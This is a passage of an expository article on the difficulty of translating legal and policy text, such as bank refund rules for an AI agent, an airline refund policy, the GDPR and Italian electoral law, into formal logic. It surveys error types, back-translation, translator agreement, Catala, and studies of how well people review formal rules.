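- The agent loses the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. The code permits trades *unless* there was contact in the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.

Another example has an extra bracket, which the compiler would catch. It would accept these three as long as the fields exist. Changing `permit` to `forbid` would correct the meaning of the last of the three.

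The rules also fail as a set. All seven requirements are written as permissions, and a call goes through if it matches any one of them. An agent that nobody has contacted for 20 minutes could therefore make a trade of any size without approval, because the reversed rule permits it and no rule prohibits it. AWS does not present these rules as the output of its translator, but the post prints each one beside a plain description of what it should do. Reviewers of translated rules rely on the same arrangement.

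### Translating back into English

Automatic checks can also provide evidence about meaning, but none can measure it directly. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) distinguish the standard a translation should meet, that both versions mean the same thing, from the test a computer can run, which only approximates that standard.

One such test is back-translation. A language model turns the formal rule back into English, and software or a person compares the result with the original sentence. Liu and Srivastva (2026) tried this in *VeriTrans* on 2,100 logic puzzles with known correct formulas. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, translated each puzzle into logic and back. Software then scored the similarity of the two English texts from 0 to 100, based on the words they shared.

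| Similarity score | Puzzles | Formulas equivalent to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% |

A low score is a useful warning, although more than half of the low-scoring formulas were right. Even in the highest-scoring group, about one formula in 60 was wrong. At that rate, a policy of 1,467 rules would contain about 25 wrong rules with excellent scores.

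Liu and Srivastva also measured how often the solver gave the right final answer, which was whether all of a puzzle's conditions could be true together. Discarding everything that scored below 75 removed about a third of the puzzles but left accuracy unchanged at about 94%. This seems to conflict with the table, probably because a wrong formula often leads to the right yes-or-no answer. Across all the groups, only about 84% of the formulas were equivalent to the correct one, so in at least a tenth of the puzzles the solver was right despite a wrong formula. Brunello and colleagues also warn about judging translations by the conclusions that follow from them.

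Counting shared words is a crude comparison, because "Verify the caller before the transfer" and "transfer before the caller verify" contain nearly the same words in a different order. A person or a stronger model would detect the difference, but might miss an ambiguity that the round trip preserves. If a model misinterprets "blocked unless approved", it can write the wrong formula and then translate that formula back as "blocked unless approved", which matches the original exactly. Liu and Srivastva acknowledge that the round trip does not test whether the formula and the sentence mean the same thing.

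Brunello and colleagues mention a version that starts from the formula. A model describes the formula in English and translates the description into a second formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The comparison is exact because both sides are formal. But the check doesn't use the original document, so it only tests whether the English description is clear enough to recover the formula.

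### Comparing several translations

A team can also have several models translate the same sentence and look for differences. If one writes `amount > 500` and another writes `amount >= 500`, a solver can find the case where they differ, a refund of exactly $500. The bank's compliance team can then decide that case without reading either formula. This requires the translations to use the same variables, which a tool schema largely guarantees. Comparing translations is harder for conditions on past actions, where a team would have to compare the rules' decisions on sample sequences of calls.

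The best evidence on requiring translators to agree comes from Automated Reasoning checks, which applies this requirement to the answers it checks, not to the policy document. Bayless and colleagues tested 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 decisions. With one translator, the system wrongly approved 27. When three had to agree, it wrongly approved 10, but it also accepted far fewer of the correct answers. Agreement helped less when language models judged the answers directly, without translating them into logic. One judge wrongly approved 35, and three who had to agree wrongly approved 30.

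If the translators made mistakes independently, agreement would remove almost all of them. In 558 of the decisions, the answer deserved rejection, and a single translator approved about 5% of these. Three independent translators with that error rate would all approve the same bad answer about once in 9,000 decisions, so the expected number of bad approvals here would be close to zero. The ten that remained suggest that the errors had common causes. One possible cause is the policy model, since all three translators worked from the same one and no person had corrected it.

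Similar models can also make the same reasoning mistake. The two Claude models that misjudged the park example both said that credits can't help because they reduce the senior discount, but neither calculated the price with credits. A third model might have done so, and choosing models from different companies may make shared mistakes rarer. Using different companies' models doesn't help when the document or the schema causes the mistake, because every translator reads those.

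Rule B has a gap of this kind. Suppose that at 10:00 a supervisor approves a $1,200 refund for a charge, and the agent issues it, then issues the same refund again at 10:05. The approval is less than 30 minutes old and the charge number matches, so Rule B allows the second refund, which goes through unless the refund tool itself refuses it. The bank's sentence requires an approval for that charge but doesn't specify whether one approval covers one refund or several. Three translators could easily agree on the published rule, and back-translation would reproduce the bank's sentence. Dogwood can express a single-use approval, but someone at the bank has to notice that the policy leaves this open.

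## How meaning is lost between legal text and logic

Most mistakes that get past automatic checks are of a few familiar kinds, and a reviewer who knows them can look for each one. The best way to expose a mistake is with a separating case, a concrete situation where the wrong reading and the right reading give different answers. Policy staff can judge such a case without reading any logic.

### A catalogue of errors

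The sentences below concern the bank, an airline and a telephone company. Some are ambiguous in English, and for those the "right" column assumes the policy's owner has chosen one reading.

| Error | Sentence | Wrong reading | Right reading | Separating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of "and" and "or" | "We refund fees charged twice or by mistake and reported within 60 days." | twice, or (by mistake and reported in time) | (twice or by mistake) and reported in time | A fee charged twice, reported after 90 days |
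| "Only if" | "The agent may issue a refund only if it has verified the caller." | permit when verified | forbid unless verified | A verified caller wants $300 at 3:00 |
| "Unless" | "An account stays frozen unless the customer shows ID." | ID shown → not frozen | no ID shown → frozen | The customer shows ID, but a court order also freezes the account |
| Boundary value | "Delays of at least 5 hours qualify." | delay > 5 | delay ≥ 5 | A delay of exactly five hours |
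| Exception elsewhere | "Passengers who did not travel get no refund." Pages later: "Passengers denied boarding get a refund." | two unconditional rules | the later rule overrides the earlier one | A passenger denied boarding |
| Silent case | "Passengers delayed by 5 hours may get a refund." | every such passenger qualifies | those who gave up the trip qualify, with no rule for the others until the airline decides | A passenger who waits six hours and then flies |
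| Undefined term | "The supplier may close a complaint if it has complied with clause (c)." | a variable `complied_c` that no rule ever sets | rules that derive `complied_c` from the steps in clause (c) | The supplier has taken every step in clause (c) |
| Time | "From 1 March, the refund limit is $2,000." | applies to every refund from 1 March | applies to charges made from 1 March | A $2,300 charge from February, refunded on 5 March |
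| Permission read as obligation | "The supplier may close a complaint if the customer consents." | consent → must close | consent → may close | The customer consents, but the supplier wants to check the repair first |

Translators get "only if" and "unless" wrong in the same way, by treating a necessary condition as sufficient. The bank's gate allows a request if at least one permission matches, so "permit when verified" would let every verified caller bypass Rule A's opening hours and $2,500 limit.

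Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, found several of these errors in translations of a single clause. The clause comes from an Australian telecommunications code and allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. One translation contained four permissions to close a complaint, one for each route, and nothing else. No rule forbids closing a complaint when none of the four routes is available, so the translation has lost the word "only" even though it looks complete. This would do no harm behind a default-deny gate, but a program that searches records for breaches would never report a wrongly closed complaint.

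The models also created variables for compliance with the three other clauses, but did not use them when translating those clauses. If a supplier followed clause (c) exactly, the rules would not record that it had complied. With an early prompt, a model wrote that the supplier *must* close a complaint once the customer consents. Better instructions removed that error, and in the reported experiments the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly.

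Time-dependent rules cause trouble partly because the data may lack the necessary date. The bank's refund call, for example, omits the date of the charge. If the new limit applies only to charges made from 1 March, the gate can't enforce it until somebody adds that date. Audits also need old versions of the rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a legal record needs both the date on which a provision applied to an act and the version in force when someone evaluated it. Without the version, an auditor might apply the new limit to February's refunds and report breaches that never happened.

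Some boundary problems are gaps in the policy itself. When Bayless and colleagues vetted an airline's refund policy, they found that it covered a death before the day of travel but left unclear what happens if the death occurs on that day. Choosing between `<` and `<=` decides whether that case is covered, so the translator should not choose alone.

### The passenger denied boarding

Exceptions are hard to translate because they often appear far from the rule they modify. A coder quoted in *Eiger* (2022) said that legal texts often start with a general claim and then add conditions or exceptions, while code often does the reverse. Provisions also often refer to one another. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) counts 79 internal cross-references in the 99 articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 85 in the 76 articles of South Korea's equivalent.

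When the translator missed such a link in the airline's refund policy, which belongs to Ryanair, it produced contradictory rules for passengers denied boarding. Reworded slightly, they were:

```
Rule 1:  flight operated and passenger did not travel  →  no refund
Rule 2:  reason is denied boarding                     →  refund
```

A passenger says the airline denied them boarding on a flight that operated, and asks whether they can get a refund. The chatbot correctly answers yes. To check the answer, the system records three facts (the flight operated, the passenger did not travel, the reason was denied boarding) and one claim (the passenger is eligible). Rule 1 makes the passenger ineligible, but Rule 2 makes them eligible. The facts therefore cannot all be true under the policy model's rules, so the system returns "Impossible".

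The answer "no" would also be judged "Impossible", so rewriting the answer does not help. In a separate experiment with policies from six businesses, Bayless and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers using the system's feedback. None of the answers first judged "Impossible" became valid within five rounds. In the airline study, this verdict consistently pointed to a fault in the rules.

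The same fault is harder to notice when a passenger gives less information. Suppose someone writes only, "My flight left without me. Can I get a refund?", and the chatbot answers no. The facts are that the flight operated and the passenger did not travel. Together with Rule 1, they entail the chatbot's answer, so the system accepts it without a warning. The correct verdict is "undecided", because the airline may have denied this passenger boarding. An answer that the system accepts although the written policy does not support it is called a false approval.

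One repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

```
Rule 1:  flight operated and passenger did not travel
         and reason is not denied boarding             →  no refund
```

Both passengers now get the right verdict, but Rule 1 needs another condition for every other exception in the policy. Anyone who adds an exception later also has to know that the general rule exists and edit it.

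### Rules that an exception can defeat

Defeasible rules avoid this by keeping the general rule and its exceptions separate. A defeasible rule gives a conclusion that normally follows, but that a stronger rule can override. The airline's policy becomes two rules and a statement of priority:

```
r:  flight operated, passenger did not travel  ⇒  no refund
s:  denied boarding                            ⇒  refund
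s > r
```

The last line means that `s` wins when both rules apply. To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule that applies. For the passenger denied boarding, `s` supports a refund and `r` opposes it, but `s` is stronger, so the passenger gets the refund. For a passenger who overslept, only `r` applies. To add an exception for bereavement, an editor writes one new rule and one new priority and leaves `r` unchanged.

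The three versions differ as follows for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated:

| Reason given | Two unconditional rules | Exception written into Rule 1 | Defeasible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied boarding | impossible | refund | refund |
| Overslept | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| None | no refund | undecided | no refund, unless a reason emerges |

If an editor forgets the line `s > r`, neither rule overrides the other, so the program reaches no conclusion for passengers denied boarding. This fault is more limited than a contradiction in ordinary logic, which would let the program prove anything about those passengers.

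The last row of the table shows a drawback of defeasible rules, which treat an exception as absent until somebody establishes it. This suits an official who must decide on the evidence submitted, but a chatbot can ask the passenger what happened. For checking a chatbot's answers, a result of "undecided" is more useful because it identifies the missing fact.

In Dogwood, a prohibition always overrides a permission. If a translator wrote the airline's general rule as a prohibition and the exception as a permission, the rules would block refunds to every passenger denied boarding. The translator has to put the exception inside the prohibition, after `unless`, as Rule B does with the supervisor's approval. Catala, a programming language for statutes, instead has general cases and exceptions built in.

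### Three people encode the Copyright Act

People with legal training also translate the same text differently. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language with defeasible rules. The assistants had worked together on a larger encoding project, but their programming experience varied.

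In the first week, each coder worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, covering research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on a list of terms and then worked alone on three other provisions. Witt and colleagues compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of terms or rules the pair shared by the average number the two had written. They repeated the comparison after a clean-up that standardised the names and repaired rules that would not run.

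| Average agreement | Week 1, no shared terms | Week 2, shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

The shared list raised agreement on terms, which was expected because the coders had just agreed on them. The more revealing result is that most of their rules still did not match, even with a common vocabulary and tidy names. The list's effect on the rules is less clear, because the second week's provisions were different and may have been easier to encode consistently. With only three coders, the exact percentages are also a poor guide to other teams' results.

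The figures overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law, since the program compared text, not meaning. For example, coders can write "If A or B, then C" as one rule or two. The act also gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, other than a computer program, an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals. One coder added "not a computer program" as a condition, while another wrote a general rule and an exception that defeats it. Witt and colleagues regard both versions as technically sound, but the two give different results when nobody has established whether the work is a computer program. In this logic, the first version applies only once somebody proves that the work isn't a computer program, whereas the general rule in the second applies until somebody proves that it is.

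Other differences were plainly about meaning. The act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders treated this as an obligation and the third did not. Under the third coder's rules, a decision-maker could ignore the effect on the market for the work without breaching any rule. Only one coder's printed rules include the fifth matter, how much of the work was copied, though the others may have covered it elsewhere. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court has considered the two separately.

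### No answer key

There is no official version against which to check which of the three encodings was correct. Australian courts have the final say on what a statute means, but they rule only when a real dispute comes before them. Witt and colleagues therefore describe encoded rules as one interpretation of the law, not an authoritative translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report that researchers have begun to question literal translation of law into code and to adopt other strategies of interpretation.

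A model's accuracy score depends partly on the expert translation it is compared with. Horner and colleagues compared their models' rules with an expert encoding of the telecommunications code. Its creators had reported 36 rules for the relevant sections, but Horner and colleagues counted 52. In one passage, the experts wrote three rules where the models typically wrote six more detailed ones, and the scoring counted the extra rules as errors. The code also requires the supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints when a customer asks for urgent treatment. The experts had left this duty out, so the models that included it lost marks. No model fully matched more than 36 of the 52 expert rules (69%). That figure measures similarity to one team's work, which is related to correctness but not the same.

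Some translations are still wrong under any sensible reading, such as one that refuses a refund to everyone denied boarding. Comparing encodings by their decisions on particular cases is better than comparing their wording, because two differently written rules may agree on every case that matters. *Explainability by design* (2025) describes a coding method that includes such cases from the start. A company encoding its own refund policy has an advantage over someone encoding a statute, because its compliance team can decide what the policy means, though not what the consumer law behind it means.

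### One electoral law, different deputies

Coppola's study of the 2022 Italian election, in which one reading of the law would have replaced four deputies with four others, traces the difference to a single provision. It distributes the parties' proportional seats among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party or coalition first receives the whole-number part of its share. The remaining seats go to the largest fractions, except that a party that has already reached its national total gets no more of them. The law does not specify when to check whether a party has reached its total, and Coppola programmed three possibilities:

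- **One constituency at a time.** The program finishes each constituency before starting the next. A party that reaches its total early misses out on remaining seats later, so the order of the constituencies matters.
- **Whole numbers first.** The program gives out the whole-number seats everywhere, then goes through the constituencies again for the remaining seats, checking the totals as it goes.
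- **Official practice.** The program gives out the whole-number seats everywhere, checks the totals once, gives out all the remaining seats, and then transfers any surplus seats to parties that have too few.

The most obvious reading of the text, going one constituency at a time, has strange effects. In Sardinia, a coalition with a fraction of 0.0062 wins a seat ahead of a party with 0.6781, because the party has already reached its total. Reversing the order of the constituencies replaces six deputies with six others. Coppola tried 1,000 random orders and got 560 different outcomes. In 29% of the orders, one or two seats were left that no rule in the text could assign. The "whole numbers first" version left two seats unassigned when the constituencies were taken in the order officials use for their worksheets.

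Under official practice, the order matters only if there are ties. Coppola's program for official practice matched the deputies who took office in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled, which is good evidence that it encoded the rest of the law faithfully. In the worksheet order, official practice and the one-at-a-time version gave every party the same number of seats, so the choice between them affected only which people were elected and where.

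Coppola does not claim that a court would accept all three readings. The law's history and purpose may well favour official practice, but that practice comes from manuals and tradition, not the text. None of the provision's words is vague, but it omits the order of the steps, so a translator who searched only for words like "reasonable" would miss the gap. A bank's policy could have the same gap if it capped total daily goodwill payments without specifying which claims to pay first.

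### Errors that automated reviewers missed

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had people check machine translations that had already passed several automatic reviews. For an article of the GDPR, a language model wrote a set of rules, a scenario ending in a yes-or-no question, and a list of facts from the scenario. A program applied the rules to the facts. Four more AI agents then scored the scenario, the form of the rules, the logic and the legal content, and the first model used their comments to try again. Samples went to human reviewers once their average score passed 70 out of 100.

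Six annotators selected 120 samples that seemed clear from the 400 that passed and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed their work. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were bad, and only one annotator judged each sample, so the study is evidence of the kinds of errors that occur but not of how often. The translations were best when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions, such as the right to take one's data to another service.

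In one case, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators, then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication details for its own HR system. The GDPR allows the provider to process such data for occupational medicine. The translation applied that exception to the whole programme instead of only to the provider, so it also classed the employer's use as lawful. Correct rules would need variables for who is using the data and for what purpose. A reviewer who checks only the conditions that are present could easily miss that these are absent. Rule B avoids a similar fault because it specifies "same charge_id".

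Another translation turned a procedural step into a condition of the right. A customer named Nina asks a company to transfer her data to a competitor, and the company wants to verify her identity first. The translated rules treat the data as hers only if the company has verified her identity, so she has no right to the transfer until the check is finished. Legally, she already has the right, and the check affects only when the company can safely act on it. A system using these rules might reject her request when it should put it on hold.

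Some translations reached the right answer for bad reasons. To establish that no exception applied, one set of rules required proof of eight negatives, such as the absence of a public-health basis. The rules should have assumed that each exception was absent unless somebody showed otherwise. The answer was still correct because the model had listed all eight negatives as facts. In other samples, the model extracted no facts, which happened to produce the expected answer of "no".

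Errors can also come from the facts, even when the rules are correct. In one scenario, the question is whether a company may change its sign-up page so that the advertising consent box is already ticked. The rules correctly covered pre-ticked boxes, but most of the extracted facts described the existing page, where the box starts empty. The program could therefore evaluate the old design and approve the change.

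### Did the translation expose the ambiguity or create it?

Supporters of formalisation can reply that many of these problems were already in the text and that translation exposed them. The Italian law strongly supports this. Coppola argues that lawyers could easily overlook its ambiguity because each clause is clear when read alone, and the gap appears only when someone carries out the steps. Vetting the airline's policy also revealed that it offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who eventually fly can claim one.

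The reply doesn't cover errors that the translation introduced. For example, Ryanair's document gives passengers denied boarding a refund, and the GDPR's medical exception does not extend to an employer's HR planning. Reviewers can distinguish these errors from ambiguity in the original text by giving that text and a separating case to two people who know the policy. If the two agree, the formal rule probably needs correcting. If they disagree, the text is ambiguous and its owner has to choose a reading. Two colleagues may share an unwritten assumption, so it helps if one of them comes from outside the team.

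Even a real ambiguity goes undetected unless somebody notices more than one reading. The translator took "final admission" in the park's price list to mean the fee before tax and continued. The resulting rule is precise, so someone who sees only the rule has less reason to suspect a problem than someone who reads the original sentence. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, warns that code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which allows developers to build in their own interpretation. Crafa's own analysis first identified the three readings of the Italian electoral law, so this is not a general objection to formalising legal texts. A wrong interpretation can do great damage, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where encoded legal errors produced hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts.

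Crafa also argues that the law needs some ambiguity so that people can apply it case by case. Where ambiguity serves that purpose, the formal rule should require a person's decision. Elsewhere, the owner should record their choice in both the written policy and the formal rule. If the airline decides that delayed passengers who eventually fly get no refund, but changes only the formal rule, its customers and staff will still read a sentence that seems to promise one.

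## Showing formal rules to people who do not read logic

The compliance officer who has to approve Rule B knows when a refund needs a supervisor, but probably can't read `context.input.charge_id`. Software can display the rule in forms that people can read without training in logic. Each form makes some mistakes easier to see and others harder, and experiments suggest that people approve many faulty rules even when the rules are shown without symbols.

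### Six displays of one rule

Rule B blocks a refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge within the last 30 minutes. Its owner could see it in any of these forms:

| Display | Makes visible | Hides | Helps catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template English | Every condition in the rule, in fixed wording | Conditions the policy has and the rule lacks | A wrong number, boundary or time window |
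| Rule beside its source sentence | The words the rule came from | Exceptions elsewhere in the document | A dropped condition, such as "for that charge" |
| Controlled English | The rule itself, as sentences a computer can run | How little the computer knows about the words | Wrong grouping of "and" and "or" |
| Decision table | The result for each combination of conditions | Details inside the column headings | Missing or conflicting combinations |
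| Block editor | How the conditions nest | Whether the blocks match the policy | Incomplete rules |
| Linked fragments | Which words became which condition | How the conditions combine | A phrase that became no condition, or the wrong one |

AWS already shows rules beside their source text. With Rule B beside its sentence, the officer can check the amount, the approval, the charge and the time window one by one. This works less well when the relevant text is elsewhere. For example, the airline's rule overlooked passengers denied boarding, but it would have matched the sentence beside it perfectly.

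Controlled English is English limited to sentence forms that software can translate into logic in only one way. One example is Logical English, which Robert Kowalski, a co-author of the 1980s program for the British Nationality Act, developed with colleagues. In that style, Rule B might read:

```
the gate blocks a refund
if the amount of the refund is more than 500
and it is not the case that
    a supervisor approved the charge of the refund
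    in the 30 minutes before the refund.
```

In Logical English, the text people read is the rule the computer runs, so anyone who edits a sentence changes what the computer does. Even changing an article can matter, because "a" introduces something new and "the" refers back to something already mentioned. If an editor changed "the charge of the refund" to "a charge", an approval for any charge would release the refund, and most readers would see nothing wrong with the sentence.

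A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the result of each:

| Amount | Approval for the same charge in the last 30 minutes | Effect of Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| $500 or less | Yes or no | None |
| Above $500 | Yes | None |
| Above $500 | No | Blocks the refund |

The officer can see at once where a refund of exactly $500 belongs. The entry in the last column has to be "none" instead of "allowed", because Rule A may still block the refund. Tables also grow quickly. A table for both rules has two options for time of day, three ranges of amounts and two options for approval, so it needs 12 rows before anyone merges them.

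In a block editor such as Blawx, a web tool for encoding law, the user builds a rule from pieces that fit together only in permitted ways. This prevents the mistakes a compiler would catch, but it doesn't stop the user from entering 5000 instead of 500. A restricted set of blocks or templates can also cause errors. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), a review of 49 publications on access-control tools, describes an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If the form has no place for a time, the administrator might leave it out and give Bob access all day. The same omission in Rule A would let the agent issue refunds at 3:00.

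### Template English and free paraphrase

Software produces template English by giving each construct in the formal language a fixed phrase and filling in the names and numbers. For Rule B, the result might be:

```
BLOCK issue_refund
WHEN   the refund's amount is more than 500
UNLESS a request_approval call finished in the last 30 minutes
       with the same charge_id as this refund
       and with the result approved = true
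```

A language model asked to explain the rule might write, "Refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval in the last half hour." That sentence is true and easier to read, but it would also naturally describe a faulty version of Rule B in which an approval for one charge releases a refund on any other. In template English, the faulty version would lack the line about `charge_id`, and the officer could notice that it was missing.

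A logician can check a template's fixed phrases once, but someone would have to check each paraphrase a model writes against its formula. Templates also make two versions of a rule easy to compare, because the wording changes only where the rule does. A model may reword a rule that has not changed, or give the same summary of two different rules. If the model was given the policy document, it may also describe what the rule should do instead of what it does, which would hide a mistake in the rule.

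This argument is based on how the two methods work, not on an experiment with reviewers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports it indirectly. The paper starts from the premise that language models often make the same mistakes, as the translators in Automated Reasoning checks seem to have done. A model that paraphrases a rule may therefore misread it in the same way as the model that wrote it.

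Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by having a model write each specification in two artificial languages with different structures. They accept the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The proportion of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best of three other methods on one set of programming tasks, and 42.9% higher on another. The method involves no human readers, but it suggests that a second view of a rule is more useful when its structure differs from the first, such as a decision table shown with a sentence.

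Template English still needs careful design. A template that renders Dogwood's `unless` as plain "unless" lets readers assume that an approved refund is always allowed. The designer could add a fixed line to every such rule: "Meeting this exception removes the block but does not permit the action." If a rule leaves its units unclear, the template's English will too, so "more than 500" could still mean cents.

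### Editing a translation piece by piece

*nl2spec* links phrases in a sentence to parts of a formula and lets the user correct the parts. Applied to Rule B, the links might look like this:

| Words in the bank's sentence | Part of the rule |
|---|---|
| "above $500" | `amount > 500` |
| "for that charge" | the same `charge_id` |
| "within the last 30 minutes" | `formerly within 30m` |

If "for that charge" had no partner in the right-hand column, the officer would know which words the translator had dropped.

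*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) translates sentences into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A language model proposes a formula and a list linking fragments of the sentence to parts of the formula. The user adds, deletes or edits entries in the list, and the model translates the sentence again with those corrections in its prompt.

One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool's formula required b exactly two steps after a, but the sentence's author meant b to hold either immediately or one step later. Another reader might expect b to hold at both of the next two steps. Once the user corrected the tool's translation of "b must hold in the next two steps", the tool produced the intended formula.

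Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate. Using Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the tool translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and a total of 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and knew the intended formulas, so the experiment shows that good corrections work but did not test whether policy staff could supply them. The user also had to write fragments in logic, such as `b | X b` for "b now or at the next step". A version for policy staff would need to show and accept these fragments in English.

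A formula can be wrong even when every fragment is right. "We refund fees charged twice or by mistake and reported within 60 days" contains three conditions, and a translator could link each one correctly but group them incorrectly. The tool therefore also has to show how the fragments are combined.

*nl2spec* also shows a confidence score, based on how often several runs of the model agree. Reviewers should not rely on such a score to decide what to skip. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a model translated a programming task 30 times. The most common result appeared eight times and was wrong, while the correct one appeared five times.

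Specifications written by newer models still need review. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether specifications written by language models could distinguish correct from incorrect code in 557 samples. Many correct programs failed the check because the specification was malformed, could not be verified or did not match the requirement.

### Catala and the French family benefits

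Displaying a rule beside its source is usually a step added after translation. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language in which the two are together from the start, because the programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath.

Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their home can leave the profit out of their taxable income if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The limit is $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for some married couples who file together. With the statute paraphrased and the code shortened, the two provisions look like this:

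```
(b)(1)     The excluded gain may not exceed $250,000.

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  For certain joint returns, the limit is $500,000.

    exception definition gain_cap
      under condition paragraph_A_applies
      consequence equals $500,000
```

The word `exception` gives the second definition priority over the first, as in the defeasible version of the airline's rules, so the code can follow the order of the statute. If the programmer omits the word, both definitions apply to a qualifying couple and the program stops with an error. Stopping is better than silently choosing a limit, but the error appears only when somebody runs the program on such a couple.

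This layout helps a lawyer check whether each paragraph has the right code. It is less helpful for seeing how distant paragraphs combine, because the code for the general limit does not refer to the exceptions that follow. A reader who stops at (b)(1) will get the wrong limit for some couples, just as a reader of the statute would.

Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer to write Catala code while a lawyer watches and reviews, because they think maintainable code needs a software engineer. Designers of block editors hope that lawyers can write the rules themselves. Merigoux and colleagues also interviewed staff at a French administration where the legal department was supposed to write a detailed specification and the programmers were supposed to code from it, often without consulting the statute. But the specification was often ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone with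 the lawyers.

Writing the code together makes the programmer and lawyer raise such questions. Section 121 requires "2 years or more" of ownership and use, but Catala has no built-in length for a year, so the programmer has to ask. The lawyer can point to a tax regulation that sets it at 365 days, so the code requires 730 days. They also have to decide whether the periods of ownership and use must overlap. The periods don't have to, and the code makes this explicit by recording them separately.

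Merigoux and colleagues also encoded France's family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. They ran test cases through their program and the state's online simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they turned to its source code, 365 lines of Python in the OpenFisca project. They found that the code omitted article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error after Merigoux and colleagues reported it.

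The discovery is good evidence for encoding a law article by article, because an article with no code beneath it is easy to spot. It is weaker evidence for Catala in particular, since a careful second program in another language might have revealed the same difference, and the authors found it by reading code, not by having lawyers review a display. The discovery also shows that tests can miss an error when none of them involves the kind of family it affects.

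Merigoux and colleagues tested whether people with legal training could review the code. They recruited 18 law students in a master's program in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. In a two-hour video session, the students heard an introduction to the project and to Section 121, read the code for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire. They then discussed the code with its authors for 15 minutes and answered the same questions again.

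The code contained a deliberate mistake, a ≤ sign replaced by ≥. After the discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues consider this very encouraging after such a short introduction, and it does show that some beginners can find an error in the code. The other five matter more for an approval process, because they certified code with a reversed comparison. Merigoux and colleagues suggest that many students declined to certify the code because they did not know American tax law, but declining was still the right answer.

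### How well people judge specifications

The most direct experiment on whether people can interpret formal specifications is reported in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). They had noticed that researchers often describe such specifications as easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

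They asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which did not move. Each specification, in signal temporal logic, set limits on where the blue agents could be and when. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
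- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60, half of which were valid. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, slightly more than the average participant scored.

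Participants approved both valid specifications and those that allowed a loss more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reviewer of Rule B could easily do the same by picturing an approved $1,200 refund, seeing that the rule allows it, and signing off. The reviewer would notice that one approval can release two refunds only by also picturing a second refund five minutes later.

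The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English with one condition per line, or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Template English closely resembles the indented format, so it may not improve accuracy either. Besides reading the conditions, a reviewer has to work out everything they allow.

Formal training helped a little. The correlation between participants' familiarity with formal methods and their scores was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in rank. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A short logic course is therefore unlikely to be enough for a compliance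 team.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning would help, with people working on problems instead of only receiving explanations. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which was higher than in the earlier study. But participants who used active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who didn't, so the study gives no reason to credit the teaching method for the higher average.

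### From a grid game to a compliance office

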